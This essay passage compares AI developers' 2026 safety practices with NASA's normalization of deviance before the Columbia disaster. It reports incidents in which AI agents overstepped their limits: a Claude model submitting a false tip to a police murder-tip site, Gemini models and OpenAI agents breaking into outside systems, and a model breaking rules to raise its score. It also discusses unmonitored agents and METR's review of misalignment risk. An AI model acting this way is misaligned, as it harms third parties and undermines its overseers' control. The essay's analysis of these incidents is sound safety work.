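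Anthropic made a comparable decision about its testing. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whereas NASA called foam strikes that did only minor damage a turnaround issue and kept flying. The break-in at Hugging Face was recent and well known, and nothing indicates that an existing rule required the suspension. This case is therefore best placed at *lesson known*, the lowest degree of awareness, which can still work when the new problem closely resembles the old one.

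In the most unusual decision, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. He had argued since September that developers must slow down because AI could outrun their ability to control it. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business had endorsed his call, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

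The delay comes closest to *term taught* because people hope the term will lead developers to act on a general worry before anything has gone wrong. But Amodei is not known to have given normalization of deviance as a reason. The delay also had no trigger, and a chief executive can end a pause he started. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic had dropped its written commitment to pause nine months before it chose to wait, so someone who read only its policy would not have expected the delay. This is another reason not to judge companies by their policy revisions alone.

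### What they missed

Other evidence from the same year is less flattering. One of the websites that Claude reached was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip there. The site marked it as spam, so it seems not to have harmed an investigation. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

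This was not normalized deviance in Vaughan's sense, because people can't get used to something they haven't noticed. It resembles the two small losses of ramp foam that nobody at NASA saw until after Columbia. All three degrees of awareness depend on someone seeing the problem, so neither an old lesson nor a new term would have helped much. Anthropic lacked a rule requiring someone to check promptly what its models had done on live websites. The case therefore ranks no higher than *lesson known*.

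There were other such gaps. According to Millar, Google announced in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. Kapoor and Narayanan cited reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked a software repository before they attacked Hugging Face, although the details surfaced only in September. If people at OpenAI knew of the earlier attack at the time, they missed a warning, as NASA did with STS-112; otherwise, OpenAI failed to detect the attack, much as NASA couldn't see foam loss on flights without usable pictures.

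According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they used internally. Leaving off a safeguard that exists on paper is much closer to what Vaughan described, particularly if the people responsible no longer consider it an exception.

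The most important evidence on this side may be a review published on October 20 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic had claimed in a report that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misaligned behavior. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

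That distinction matters because these companies are trying to increase capability. To cause a catastrophe, a model has to attempt something harmful, get past the safeguards and be able to carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 5 percent, 50 percent and 1 percent. The risk is then one in 4,000. If the first two chances stay the same for the next model but the third rises to 50 percent, the risk becomes one in 80. Developers could have learned almost nothing about this increase from the earlier model's record, just as engineers could learn little from small foam strikes about what a large piece would do to a wing.

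OpenAI had described its own position similarly in April 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. Both companies had been told or had said themselves that past safety was a poor guide to the future, which most shuttle managers had not understood about foam.

Judged by the three degrees, METR's review shows a rule that only partly binds Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. METR had also run an earlier pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. NASA never had an outsider examine its case for flying with foam in such detail. But there is no sign that Anthropic had to stop anything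 when its reviewer found the argument inadequate. NASA's rules for the O-rings had the same gap, since they required a written justification before each launch but didn't say what would happen if the justification was poor.

### How AI developers differ from NASA

NASA had a simple written rule against shedding debris, so an inspector could still call the foam loss of 1997 a violation after sixteen years of exceptions. AI developers have few limits like that. OpenAI's framework refers to "meaningful" increases in risk and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and the Future of Life Institute advised the company to make its thresholds measurable. With standards this flexible, a company can approve one model after another without visibly departing from them. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that in a young field, practices that would look deviant against a mature standard become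 the standard.

Clear rules are possible, however. OpenAI's 30-minute limit and its requirement to monitor every training run that involves tools are two examples. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. But if OpenAI adopts the documentation requirement, people will at least be able to tell when someone skips it.

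AI systems also change much faster than the shuttle did. NASA flew one basic design for thirty years, so its record of past flights was at least partly about the same vehicle. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, shelved it and released its successor in November. A safe year with older models is therefore even weaker evidence than a safe year of shuttle flights. But people also have less time to get used to any one model's quirks. If they normalize anything, it will more likely be a habit that carries over from model to model, such as running tests with live internet access or leaving some agents unmonitored.

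AI developers can also be unsure what kind of problem they have. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that many AI safety researchers saw the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of alignment. The two proposed a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. If the problem is a weak test environment, engineers can repair it and carry on, but if the problem is the model's tendency to break rules to get a better score, a stronger environment only contains that tendency. NASA's tile repairs similarly did not stop the foam from falling.

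NASA had budgets and deadlines, but no competitor was about to launch a shuttle. An AI company that stops may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, along with its influence over how the technology develops. This gives it a better excuse for continuing than NASA had. The excuse is also harder to test, because each company can point to the others, whereas NASA's limits on foam loss didn't depend on how much foam other countries' rockets shed.

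Although laws could give every company the same standard, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The state can penalize a company for ignoring its framework, but the company writes the standard and can revise it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
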